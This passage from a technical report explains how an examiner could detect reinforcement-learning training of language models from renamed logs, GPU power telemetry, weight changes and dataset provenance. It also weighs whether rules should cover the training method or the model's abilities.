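| Arithmetic relations, such as advantages that sum to zero | One particular algorithm, which another could replace |
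| Generating, scoring, updating and passing on the new weights, cycle after cycle | The run would no longer be RL |

The ranking follows from the definition of RL as training that scores a model's own outputs and uses the scores to determine how its weights change. An RL run therefore has to generate outputs, score them, and make the update depend on the scores. To keep training on the model's own outputs, it also has to use the updated weights in the next round of generation.

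The definition requires nothing else. *Lecture 4*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, gives the simplest RL loss in three lines of code, using only the rewards, their average and the log probabilities of the answers.

Arithmetic relations rank higher because they come from the rule that turns scores into updates. They hold whatever the columns are called, and an examiner can recalculate them. But each relation is specific to an algorithm. For example, advantages in GRPO sum to zero within each group, but advantages in a run with a critic need not.

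Another reason the work itself ranks highest is that it leaves traces in more than one place. The trainer, inference engine, scoring program and network each produce their own records, often in different formats. An examiner can check whether the number of tokens one program generated matches the number another trained on. Weight transfer is the least visible part, because a trainer that shares GPUs with the rollout engine may hardly move the weights.

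### A blind reading of six columns

The numbers below are invented. Suppose an examiner receives this log, with the names removed and one line per training step.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 1,630 | 35.9 | 0.00000 | 0.875 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.2969 | 1,912 | 41.0 | 0.00002 | 0.875 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.2344 | 1,475 | 32.6 | 0.00007 | 0.750 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.3281 | 2,048 | 44.1 | 0.00012 | 0.875 | 4.2 |
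| 5 | 0.3125 | 1,788 | 38.5 | 0.00019 | 0.625 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0.3594 | 2,048 | 43.7 | 0.00021 | 0.875 | 4.2 |

Column A looks like the share of 64 attempts that passed. If a scorer gives 1 or 0 to each of n attempts, the average must be a multiple of 1/n, so the examiner looks for the smallest n that gives a whole number when multiplied by each entry. With n = 64, the results are 16, 19, 15, 21, 20 and 23, apart from rounding errors of at most 0.002. The probability that six arbitrary four-decimal numbers would fit this well is below one in a trillion.

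The test works only if the values are logged with enough decimal places. With 8,192 attempts per step, the multiples of 1/n are 0.00012 apart, so about 82% of arbitrary four-decimal numbers would pass. The test also misses RL runs with graded rewards, such as partial credit or a penalty for length. It gives a false alarm for any pass rate from outside RL training, such as the accuracy on a fixed set of 64 test questions. It can also give one for DPO, because DPO software logs how often the better answer of a pair has the higher "reward".

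Column B contains whole numbers that reach 2,048 twice and never exceed it, which suggests a length limit. Column C is about 0.02 times B, plus 3 or 4. If B is the longest output in tokens and C is a time in seconds, this fits a model generating one token after another at about 50 tokens per second, with a fixed 3 or 4 seconds added.

SFT can produce a false alarm because longer examples also take longer to process, although 20 milliseconds per extra token would be surprisingly slow. An evaluation can produce a more convincing one because it generates text the same way RL does. The test can also miss asynchronous RL runs and runs where every step contains an answer at the length limit.

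**Column D** starts at zero and grows, as reference KL normally does, but so do many other quantities. The most common is a learning rate that warms up from zero, though that usually rises by the same amount at every step, and D does not. Even if D is reference KL, an SFT run may log that too.

DPO's "rewards" start at zero too, because the policy and the reference policy are initially the same model. In a sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, about 8% of the way through a run, the better answers have an average reward of 0.054 and the worse ones 0.032. The loss helps to identify a DPO log. It is −log σ(m), where m is the difference between the two rewards and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so it starts at log 2, or 0.693. In the sample log it is 0.684. The log also has a column for the difference, but the value there is 0.0021, while the two rewards are 0.0215 apart. The software has probably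 multiplied the difference by a coefficient of 0.1, so an examiner testing relations between columns should allow for a constant factor.

The entries in **column E** are all multiples of 1/8. The examiner asks for the individual values behind step 5 and finds eight attempts at one prompt, three with 0.625 and five with −0.375, which add up to zero. These are the GRPO advantages for three right answers out of eight, without division by the standard deviation. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a right answer has an advantage of 1 − k/R when k of R answers are right. Column E is therefore the largest advantage in each step, and the 64 attempts in column A consist of eight attempts at each of eight prompts.

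Subtracting the average from any list of numbers makes it sum to zero, so test scores that an analyst has centred for a report can cause a false alarm. The zero-sum test also misses PPO and the quantile-based variant of GRPO by Wu and colleagues. If the software divides by the standard deviation, the entries are no longer multiples of 1/8, but each group still sums to zero.

The time in column F hardly changes with the length of the outputs. This is consistent with a transfer of the whole model, which is the same size at every step, but also with an optimiser update or any other fixed task. Column F alone is the weakest evidence of the six columns, but it becomes one of the strongest if the network's counters show that an amount of data equal to the size of the model leaves the trainer at every step.

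An SFT run with an evaluation after every step would explain columns A to D of the table, and F if the trainer sent its weights to an inference server. It would not explain E, because evaluation doesn't require centring scores within groups. A job that only generates and scores text for later use might centre the scores, but its model would not change, so D would stay at zero. GRPO explains all six columns, and so could some recipes that select answers by score and then imitate them (see the next section).

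The reading still depends on whether the developer logged these six quantities. A log with only a loss, a gradient norm and a learning rate contains much less to test.

No published test appears to measure how accurately examiners can identify RL from logs with changed names, so the error rates of the blind reading are unknown. The nearest study is probably *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which tries to determine whether particular prompts were used in a model's RL training. Its auditor already knows that the developer used RL, and sees the finished model but no training logs. A test on renamed logs would be fairly easy to run, since open software can produce as many RL, SFT and DPO logs as needed.

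### Power and telemetry

An examiner who doesn't trust the logs can measure the hardware instead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The training runs covered supervised training, several ways of splitting a model or its data across GPUs, LoRA fine-tuning (which trains a small set of added weights), and disguised versions of training. RL is not among the listed workloads, so the 98.2% doesn't directly measure how well the classifier detects RL.

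Such a classifier might mislabel an RL job, because the rollout is inference and the update is training. The 98.2% figure is for 30-second windows, and a rollout of several minutes would fill many of them with what looks like ordinary inference for customers. If the run splits its GPUs between rollout and update, some would look like inference all the time and others like training.

Other measurements have the same gap. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. It recorded each model during inference and three forms of fine-tuning, in five-second windows that are far shorter than a typical RL step. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power measurements, uses fine-tuning to represent all training.

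Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training with a power meter outside the developer's control. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives the power draw a regular rhythm. In simulations of training, fine-tuning and inference, with no attempt at concealment, the method found at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues stress that the meter detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself. Other work can also be periodic. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, for example, a server's power draw repeats when a group of requests starts and finishes together, and rollouts often start together.

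RL on shared GPUs should also show a slower cycle, with minutes of inference followed by a short period of training. This cycle might distinguish it from plain SFT, but an SFT run with frequent evaluations would alternate too. None of these studies tested the idea.

### How far the weights move

If the developer saved checkpoints, an examiner can subtract the weights before a run from the weights after it, without using any metric names. GRPO and similar methods usually change the weights much less than SFT does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) trained two models separately with RL and with SFT and calculated a relative measure of the change:

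| Starting model | After RL | After SFT | SFT divided by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00143 | 0.00347 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00136 | 0.00944 | 6.9 |

The gap can be wider when RL follows SFT. In models trained with both, *GRRR* (2026) found that the change from the RL stage was between 0.004 and 0.17 times the size of the total change. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports the same imbalance in a 4-billion-parameter model. *ISO* (2026) compared the singular values of the weight matrices, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. Starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model, SFT's change was two to three orders of magnitude more concentrated in these values than RL's. But the two runs also used different data and optimisation procedures, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

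Researchers disagree about whether RL changes only a small part of the model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) popularised the idea. About 80% of the weights were still unchanged late in one RL run, and 86% were unchanged in another run with over 20 times as many updates. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that RL changed fewer weights than SFT, counting only changes above 0.00001.

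These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a change. In the GRPO run that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured, the trainer kept the weights in a 32-bit format (FP32) and sent the rollout workers a copy in a less precise 16-bit format (BF16). Almost every 32-bit weight changed at each update, but most of the changes were too small to survive rounding. Verma set a much higher threshold and found no changed weights at all. The results from runs with GRPO or similar methods look like this:

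| Source | What counts as a change | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| *SparseRL-Sync* | Any difference in FP32, per update | Over 99.4% |
| *SparseRL-Sync* | Any difference in BF16, per transfer | Under 1% |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) | More than 0.00001, over a stage of training | About 12% |
| Verma | More than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights, over the run | 0% |

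Near 0.02, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. The usual optimisers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. At verl's default learning rate for RL, 0.000001, the change would take about 60 updates in the same direction, compared with about six at its default rate for SFT, which is ten times higher. Some of the apparent difference between RL and SFT may therefore come from the learning rate, and a short SFT run at a low rate could leave most of the rounded weights unchanged.

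A sparse weight change may indicate familiar training text rather than RL. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* found that SFT also left most weights unchanged when its examples resembled the model's own output, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only 6.8% unchanged. RL's training text is familiar because the model generates it.

Reward-driven methods don't always make small changes either. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the reward. Evolution strategies reached similar accuracy but left only 2 to 4% of the weights nearly unchanged, compared with 88% for GRPO. The size of the change also varies among ordinary RL runs. In Verma's measurements, a run that trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model moved them about seven times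 as far, in relative terms, as a LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model. That difference is as large as the widest gap between RL and SFT in *Sparse but Critical*.

The direction of the weight change may be more informative than its size. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found that GRPO with fresh rollouts moved the weights in a direction almost at right angles to SFT's. GRPO on a fixed set of stored answers stayed much closer to SFT, with a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 would mean the same direction). This suggests fresh generation accounts for much of the difference. However, *GRRR* found that SFT and RL updates were substantially better aligned when both started from the same base model than when RL followed SFT, so an examiner would need to know the starting checkpoint before interpreting the angle between two updates.

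Measurements of a model's internal activity support the same conclusion. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with SFT and RL from the same starting points and on the same data. SFT quickly added many specialised internal features, while RL made smaller changes that continued to develop during training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared such changes with the variation between repeated runs. The SFT model fell outside the range of that variation by five times the range's width, but none of five comparisons between a base model and an RL model fell outside it. The test can therefore detect SFT, but a negative result could mean RL, very light SFT or hardly any training. According to the study, RL may still have an effect too small for the test to detect.

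Some traces of SFT also survive later RL. Companies can watermark their models' text by using a secret key to slightly bias the choice of words. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) found that a model trained with SFT on watermarked text keeps a detectable trace of the key, and that later RL did not remove it. The key's owner could use this to show that a model described as purely RL-trained had also learned by imitation.

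An examiner with the starting checkpoint and the data could make these comparisons fairer by training a control, using a short SFT run with the same learning rate, number format and number of updates. This would show how far imitation alone moves that model's weights. If the declared run moved them much less, or in a very different direction, that would be modest evidence of RL.

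## Training that has the effect of reinforcement learning without its usual logs

In the runs described so far, a single job generated the answers, scored them and updated the weights. A developer can also split this work into separate jobs, ending with a plain SFT job that trains on the answers that scored well. The model still learns from its own scored outputs, so this is RL under this report's definition, but the training job's log looks like an SFT log. Some preference tuning can be mistaken for RL because its log contains rewards, although the model generates nothing during training.

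### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference tuning. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30, at a temperature high enough that they differ.
2. A reward model or a program scores the answers.
3. A filter keeps the answers that pass, or the best few, and discards the rest.
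4. An SFT job trains the model on the remaining answers as ordinary examples.

If a model answers 1,000 maths questions eight times each and three in eight answers are correct, the SFT job trains on those 3,000 answers and not on the other 5,000. The developer can then stop, or repeat the process from step 1 with the new model.

Researchers disagree about what to call this. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe their version, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), as "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for language models. In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is itself a kind of filtered SFT. An examiner can avoid the dispute by working out what the weight update does.

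### Why the update matches a policy gradient

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. RL tries to raise the expected reward

J = Σ π(y) × r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The gradient ∇J is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y),

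∇J = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y)

This is the average of r × ∇log π over answers drawn from the policy, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling. Suppose the policy writes N fresh answers and K of them are right. The wrong answers contribute nothing, and the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ ∇log π(yᵢ)

with the sum over the K right answers. SFT on the same K answers has the loss −(1/K) × Σ log π(yᵢ), and the step that lowers it fastest is

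(1/K) × Σ ∇log π(yᵢ)

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning follows the policy gradient without a baseline, because both sum the same gradients over the correct answers. If K of N sampled answers are correct, the SFT step is N/K times as large, or 2.67 times when three of eight are correct, but a smaller learning rate would cancel the difference. The training log shows only the average of −log p over the kept answers, with no reward or advantage.

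*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that right and wrong answers have equal and opposite gradients at the steps where they differ. With rewards of 0 and 1, the derivation doesn't need that assumption.

The match is exact only for the first update after sampling, because each update changes the policy and makes the stored answers slightly out of date. An exact match also requires the filter to keep every right answer, including duplicates. If the filter keeps only one per prompt, hard prompts get more weight than they would in the policy gradient.

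SFT on text from other sources doesn't have this property. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite its gradient as a policy gradient that rewards only an exact copy of the example, with the reward weighted by 1/π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives that example. If the model gives a human-written answer a probability of 0.001, the weight is 1,000. When the model samples its own answers, one with that probability appears about once in a thousand samples, which cancels the weight.

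Wu and colleagues also tried to remove the weight from SFT by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. On five maths benchmarks, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SFT on the same data. Such a run has no rollouts or scorer, but the modified loss, −p log p, can't exceed 0.37 for any token, so an examiner who sees an SFT loss that never rises above that value could check the loss code.

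### How close the results come

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with several RL methods in verl, using problems from a collection of about 860,000. In each iteration, the current model answered 1,024 problems four times. The scores below are averages over three maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
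| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT, which needs only a supervised loss, achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model. RAFT++ came closer by adding the probability ratio and clipping from PPO. These additions require the probability of each token under the policy that generated it, so a RAFT++ run can produce some of the usual RL metrics.

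Samineni and colleagues tested a version that raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with equal weight on each. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 91.5% on the GSM8K school maths problems, compared with 92.1% when trained with GRPO. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 83.7%, compared with 82.4% with GRPO. An examiner could recognise this version more easily, because including wrong answers lets the loss become negative.

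*Is It RL or Data* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger gap. The task was to apply a chain of operations to a range of whole numbers, such as keeping the even ones, squaring them and giving the median. For rejection sampling, Qwen3-4B-Base answered each training problem 192 times before training, and the SFT runs used only those answers. GRPO generated new answers from the current policy at each of its 300 steps. The starting model solved 67.3% of the 300 test problems.

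| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed problems with some right and some wrong answers | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chaudhry chose the best of nine settings for each rejection-sampling row and used a single recipe for GRPO. In the last row, Chaudhry tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Chaudhry had predicted that removing those problems from rejection sampling would close most of the gap, but removing them didn't help.

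Three rounds of training on the 73 problems, with answers resampled from the latest model for the second and third, raised the score from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. This 3.2-point gain is not much larger than the difference of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry found when testing the same model on a different machine.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current policy at every iteration, while Chaudhry sampled once or three times and tested only one model on one artificial task. Together, the results suggest that an examiner should find out how many times the developer resampled, since a single round is close to ordinary SFT on good examples and a few hundred rounds are close to GRPO in both mathematics and results.

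### What wrong answers and fresh samples add

When samples are drawn fresh from the current policy, training on right answers alone pushes the policy in the same average direction as training on both right and wrong answers. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one.

Real batches are small, however, so chance matters. Suppose the policy always gets a question right but can solve it in many ways. In GRPO, all eight sampled solutions have zero advantage, so they don't change the policy. Rejection sampling makes those eight more likely, at the expense of equally good solutions that weren't sampled. Over many steps, this could reduce the variety of the policy's solutions. This may partly explain why Xiong and colleagues saw entropy fall much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. RAFT++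 learned faster at first, slowed around iteration 100, and eventually fell behind GRPO.

Training on wrong answers can also do harm. When Xiong and colleagues trained with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, discarding prompts on which every answer was wrong helped more than discarding those on which every answer was right. GRPO skips both kinds of prompt automatically. Samineni and colleagues tested models on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic. Adding wrong answers to the training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 53.6% to 65.9%, but lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 44.0% to 37.9%. Both models scored zero when trained on wrong answers alone.

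Fresh samples help most with hard problems. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, 192 attempts at each will yield about 2 right answers to the hard problem and 173 to the easy one. Once training has raised the model's success rate on the hard problem to 10%, 192 new attempts would yield about 19 right answers, but the old dataset still has only 2. In Chaudhry's mixed set, about a third of the problems were hard, yet they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. On hard test problems, the starting model scored 29.0%, rejection sampling between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO up to 58.0%.

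Fresh sampling also makes it safer to train on wrong answers. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain that making a stored wrong answer less likely always improves the loss, which eventually ruins the model. A policy that generates fresh samples rarely writes such an unlikely answer again, so training stops lowering its probability. For stored data, Le Roux and colleagues reduce the weight of a wrong answer as its probability falls below what it was at sampling. Their method can run entirely offline, but it needs each answer's reward and original probability. A dataset that has both fields and includes wrong answers was probably not meant for ordinary SFT.

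### Finding the generation and filtering jobs

Since the training log shows only the last step of a round, the examiner has to look for the other steps in the cluster's job history. A round might consist of a generation job that loads checkpoint 3, a scoring job that reads the generated output, and an SFT job that starts from checkpoint 3 and saves checkpoint 4. The next round then begins with a generation job that loads checkpoint 4. Repeated rounds, each starting from the checkpoint saved by the previous one, amount to the RL cycle.

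The jobs may be far apart in time. Lambert's sample code generates and scores the answers once, then reuses them for four different SFT runs. Tracing the dataset is therefore safer than looking for jobs that ran close together.

The dataset can also reveal the method. Chaudhry's mixed set averages more than 80 answers per problem, with far more for easy problems than for hard ones, and every answer is correct. People rarely write data like that. The unfiltered file is even more useful because it shows how many answers the developer sampled and what share passed.

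An examiner with the starting checkpoint can test whether that model wrote the answers. A model usually predicts its own text well, so the SFT loss should start close to the model's entropy. *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 100 maths problems. The model predicted answers from its own earlier checkpoints almost as well as its current ones, and much better than answers from GLM-5.2, another developer's model. A low starting loss is only a hint, since simple or familiar text also produces one. A better test is to have the checkpoint answer the same prompts and compare the loss on the new answers with the loss on the dataset.

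### SFT on an agent's trajectories

A model can also learn through SFT what another model learned through RL. The clearest evidence comes from *ROSS*, which reuses trajectories from RL runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A verifier keeps the successful ones, GLM-5.2 marks the useful passages in each, and an SFT run trains the model on those passages, with the rest of the trajectory as context.

In the agentic experiment, the model fixed bugs in code repositories. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was 60.8% before RL, 64.2% after RL and 68.4% after the additional SFT. SFT on all the successful trajectories, without GLM-5.2's selection, reached only 65.2%.

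In single-turn maths and coding, *ROSS* also applied the same SFT to the original model, which had received none of the RL weight updates. Its average maths score rose from 72.8% to 77.1%, compared with 75.2% for the model trained with RL. Its score on a coding benchmark rose from 57.2% to 61.3%, compared with 59.0% for the RL-trained model. The logs of these SFT runs would show no RL, yet the runs produced models that scored higher than those from the RL runs. GLM-5.2's judgement accounts for some of the improvement, and *ROSS* doesn't report the same test for the agentic task.

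The key record in such a case is where the dataset came from. Trajectories from an RL run may still be labelled with step numbers or checkpoint names, and the number of trajectories should be consistent with the run's settings. The maths dataset in *ROSS* came from 48 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 49,152 attempts. Of these, 35,700 were successful, a pass rate of 73%, which is plausible for a model with a similar score on maths tests.

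If another company trained the agent, the developer may have no RL records. The examiner can still count the turns in the dataset, check whether the SFT run masked tool output, and ask which model generated the trajectories. The examiner would then report SFT on agentic data and leave open how the agent itself was trained until its maker provides records.

### Preference optimisation

DPO learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers, but its log can look like an RL log because it may include a KL coefficient, a reference policy and "rewards" that no scorer produced. The DPO code that Lambert reproduces includes a comment that these rewards are for logging only.

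The rewards logged in DPO can fall while the training works as designed. DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the rewards of the better and worse answers, and this often makes both answers less likely. If the better answer's reward goes from 0 to −0.5 and the worse one's from 0 to −1.5, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. Someone who mistook the better answer's reward for an RL reward would think the run was failing.

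A DPO run has no generation timings, rollout workers or weight transfers. It may not even load the reference model, because the developer can calculate that model's probabilities once and store them.

Whether DPO counts as RL depends on which model generated the answers and when. For Olmo 3, an open model, the better answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the worse ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, so the model being trained didn't learn from its own outputs. Tülu 3's pairs included some of the model's own answers. Online DPO generates new answers from the current model and judges them during training, which makes it RL under the definition used here. The metric names can be the same in all three cases, so the examiner needs to know where the pairs came from and whether any generation jobs ran between rounds.

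### Pipelines that alternate between RL and SFT

Some developers alternate between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching the web. Each round of GRPO produced 128,000 trajectories, from 16 attempts at each of 8,000 questions. For each question, a filter kept the correct, properly formatted attempt with the most searches. From the attempts kept in all rounds so far, it then selected the 2,000 with the most searches.

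An SFT run then trained the original model on those 2,000 trajectories, with the search results masked out of the loss, and the next round of GRPO started from the resulting model. Over three rounds, the average score rose from 74.2% to 76.2% on four sets of questions like those in the training data, and from 51.5% to 53.7% on three other sets. Training with RL alone on the same questions gave third-round scores of 73.8% and 53.2%, so alternating SFT and RL helped only a little.

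The experiment tracker would show RL runs of about 62 steps alternating with SFT runs of about 31. An examiner who traced only the weights would miss most of these runs. Each SFT run restarts from the original model, so the final model's weights come from one SFT run and one RL run, although two earlier RL rounds produced the examples for that SFT run. If the developer released the SFT model instead, its weights would not have been trained with RL. Zhang and colleagues found that the SFT models also improved from round to round, so the RL clearly influenced them through the data. The examiner therefore has to trace the source of every dataset as well as every checkpoint.

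### Should a rule cover the method or the ability?

A rule about agentic RL could apply to how a developer trains a model or to what the finished model can do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the first approach by having inspectors compare training code with a list of approved techniques. Aguirre prefers the second and would set obligations according to a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence.

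The best argument for regulating the method is that inspectors can read code, data and settings before a run starts, when the model they are worried about doesn't exist yet. Ability tests come later, and their results depend on the time limits and the software around the model. Chaudhry's experiment gives some support to regulating the method, since a rule limited to training on fresh samples would have covered the GRPO run, which raised the model's accuracy by 7 to 12 points, while one round of filtered SFT barely changed it. The method may also matter for its own sake, because if Bengio and colleagues are right that post-training gives models goals, an ability test could miss the change.

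Supporters of an ability rule can reply that what a model does affects people, however its developer calculated the gradient. RAFT produced most of GRPO's gain with a supervised loss, and *ROSS* produced a larger gain than the original RL run in a model that had received none of that run's weight updates. A rule that names RL would lead to disputes over whether it covers either case. Such a rule would also apply to a short run on school maths that leaves a model no better at acting on a computer.

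A method rule could instead cover any training on model outputs that a scorer selected. That would include rejection sampling, online DPO and SFT on an agent's successful trajectories. It would also include a lot of ordinary fine-tuning, because developers now filter much of their training text from the outputs of other models. The rule is therefore too broad for a ban, but it could require developers to disclose where their data came from and how many times they resampled. Ability tests could then determine which models face restrictions. Combining the two seems better than relying on either kind of rule alone, because inspectors could use the disclosures to identify which models to test as agents.

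Limits on computation have the same problem, because much of the work may happen outside the job that counts as training. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes roughly 6. If a model writes eight equally long answers and the developer trains once on the three correct ones, generation accounts for 47% of the computation (8 × 2 = 16, compared with 3 × 6 = 18 for training). If the developer keeps one answer in 30, generation accounts for 91%. A limit such as the draft treaty's 10²³ FLOP for post-training would need a rule on whether those generation jobs count.
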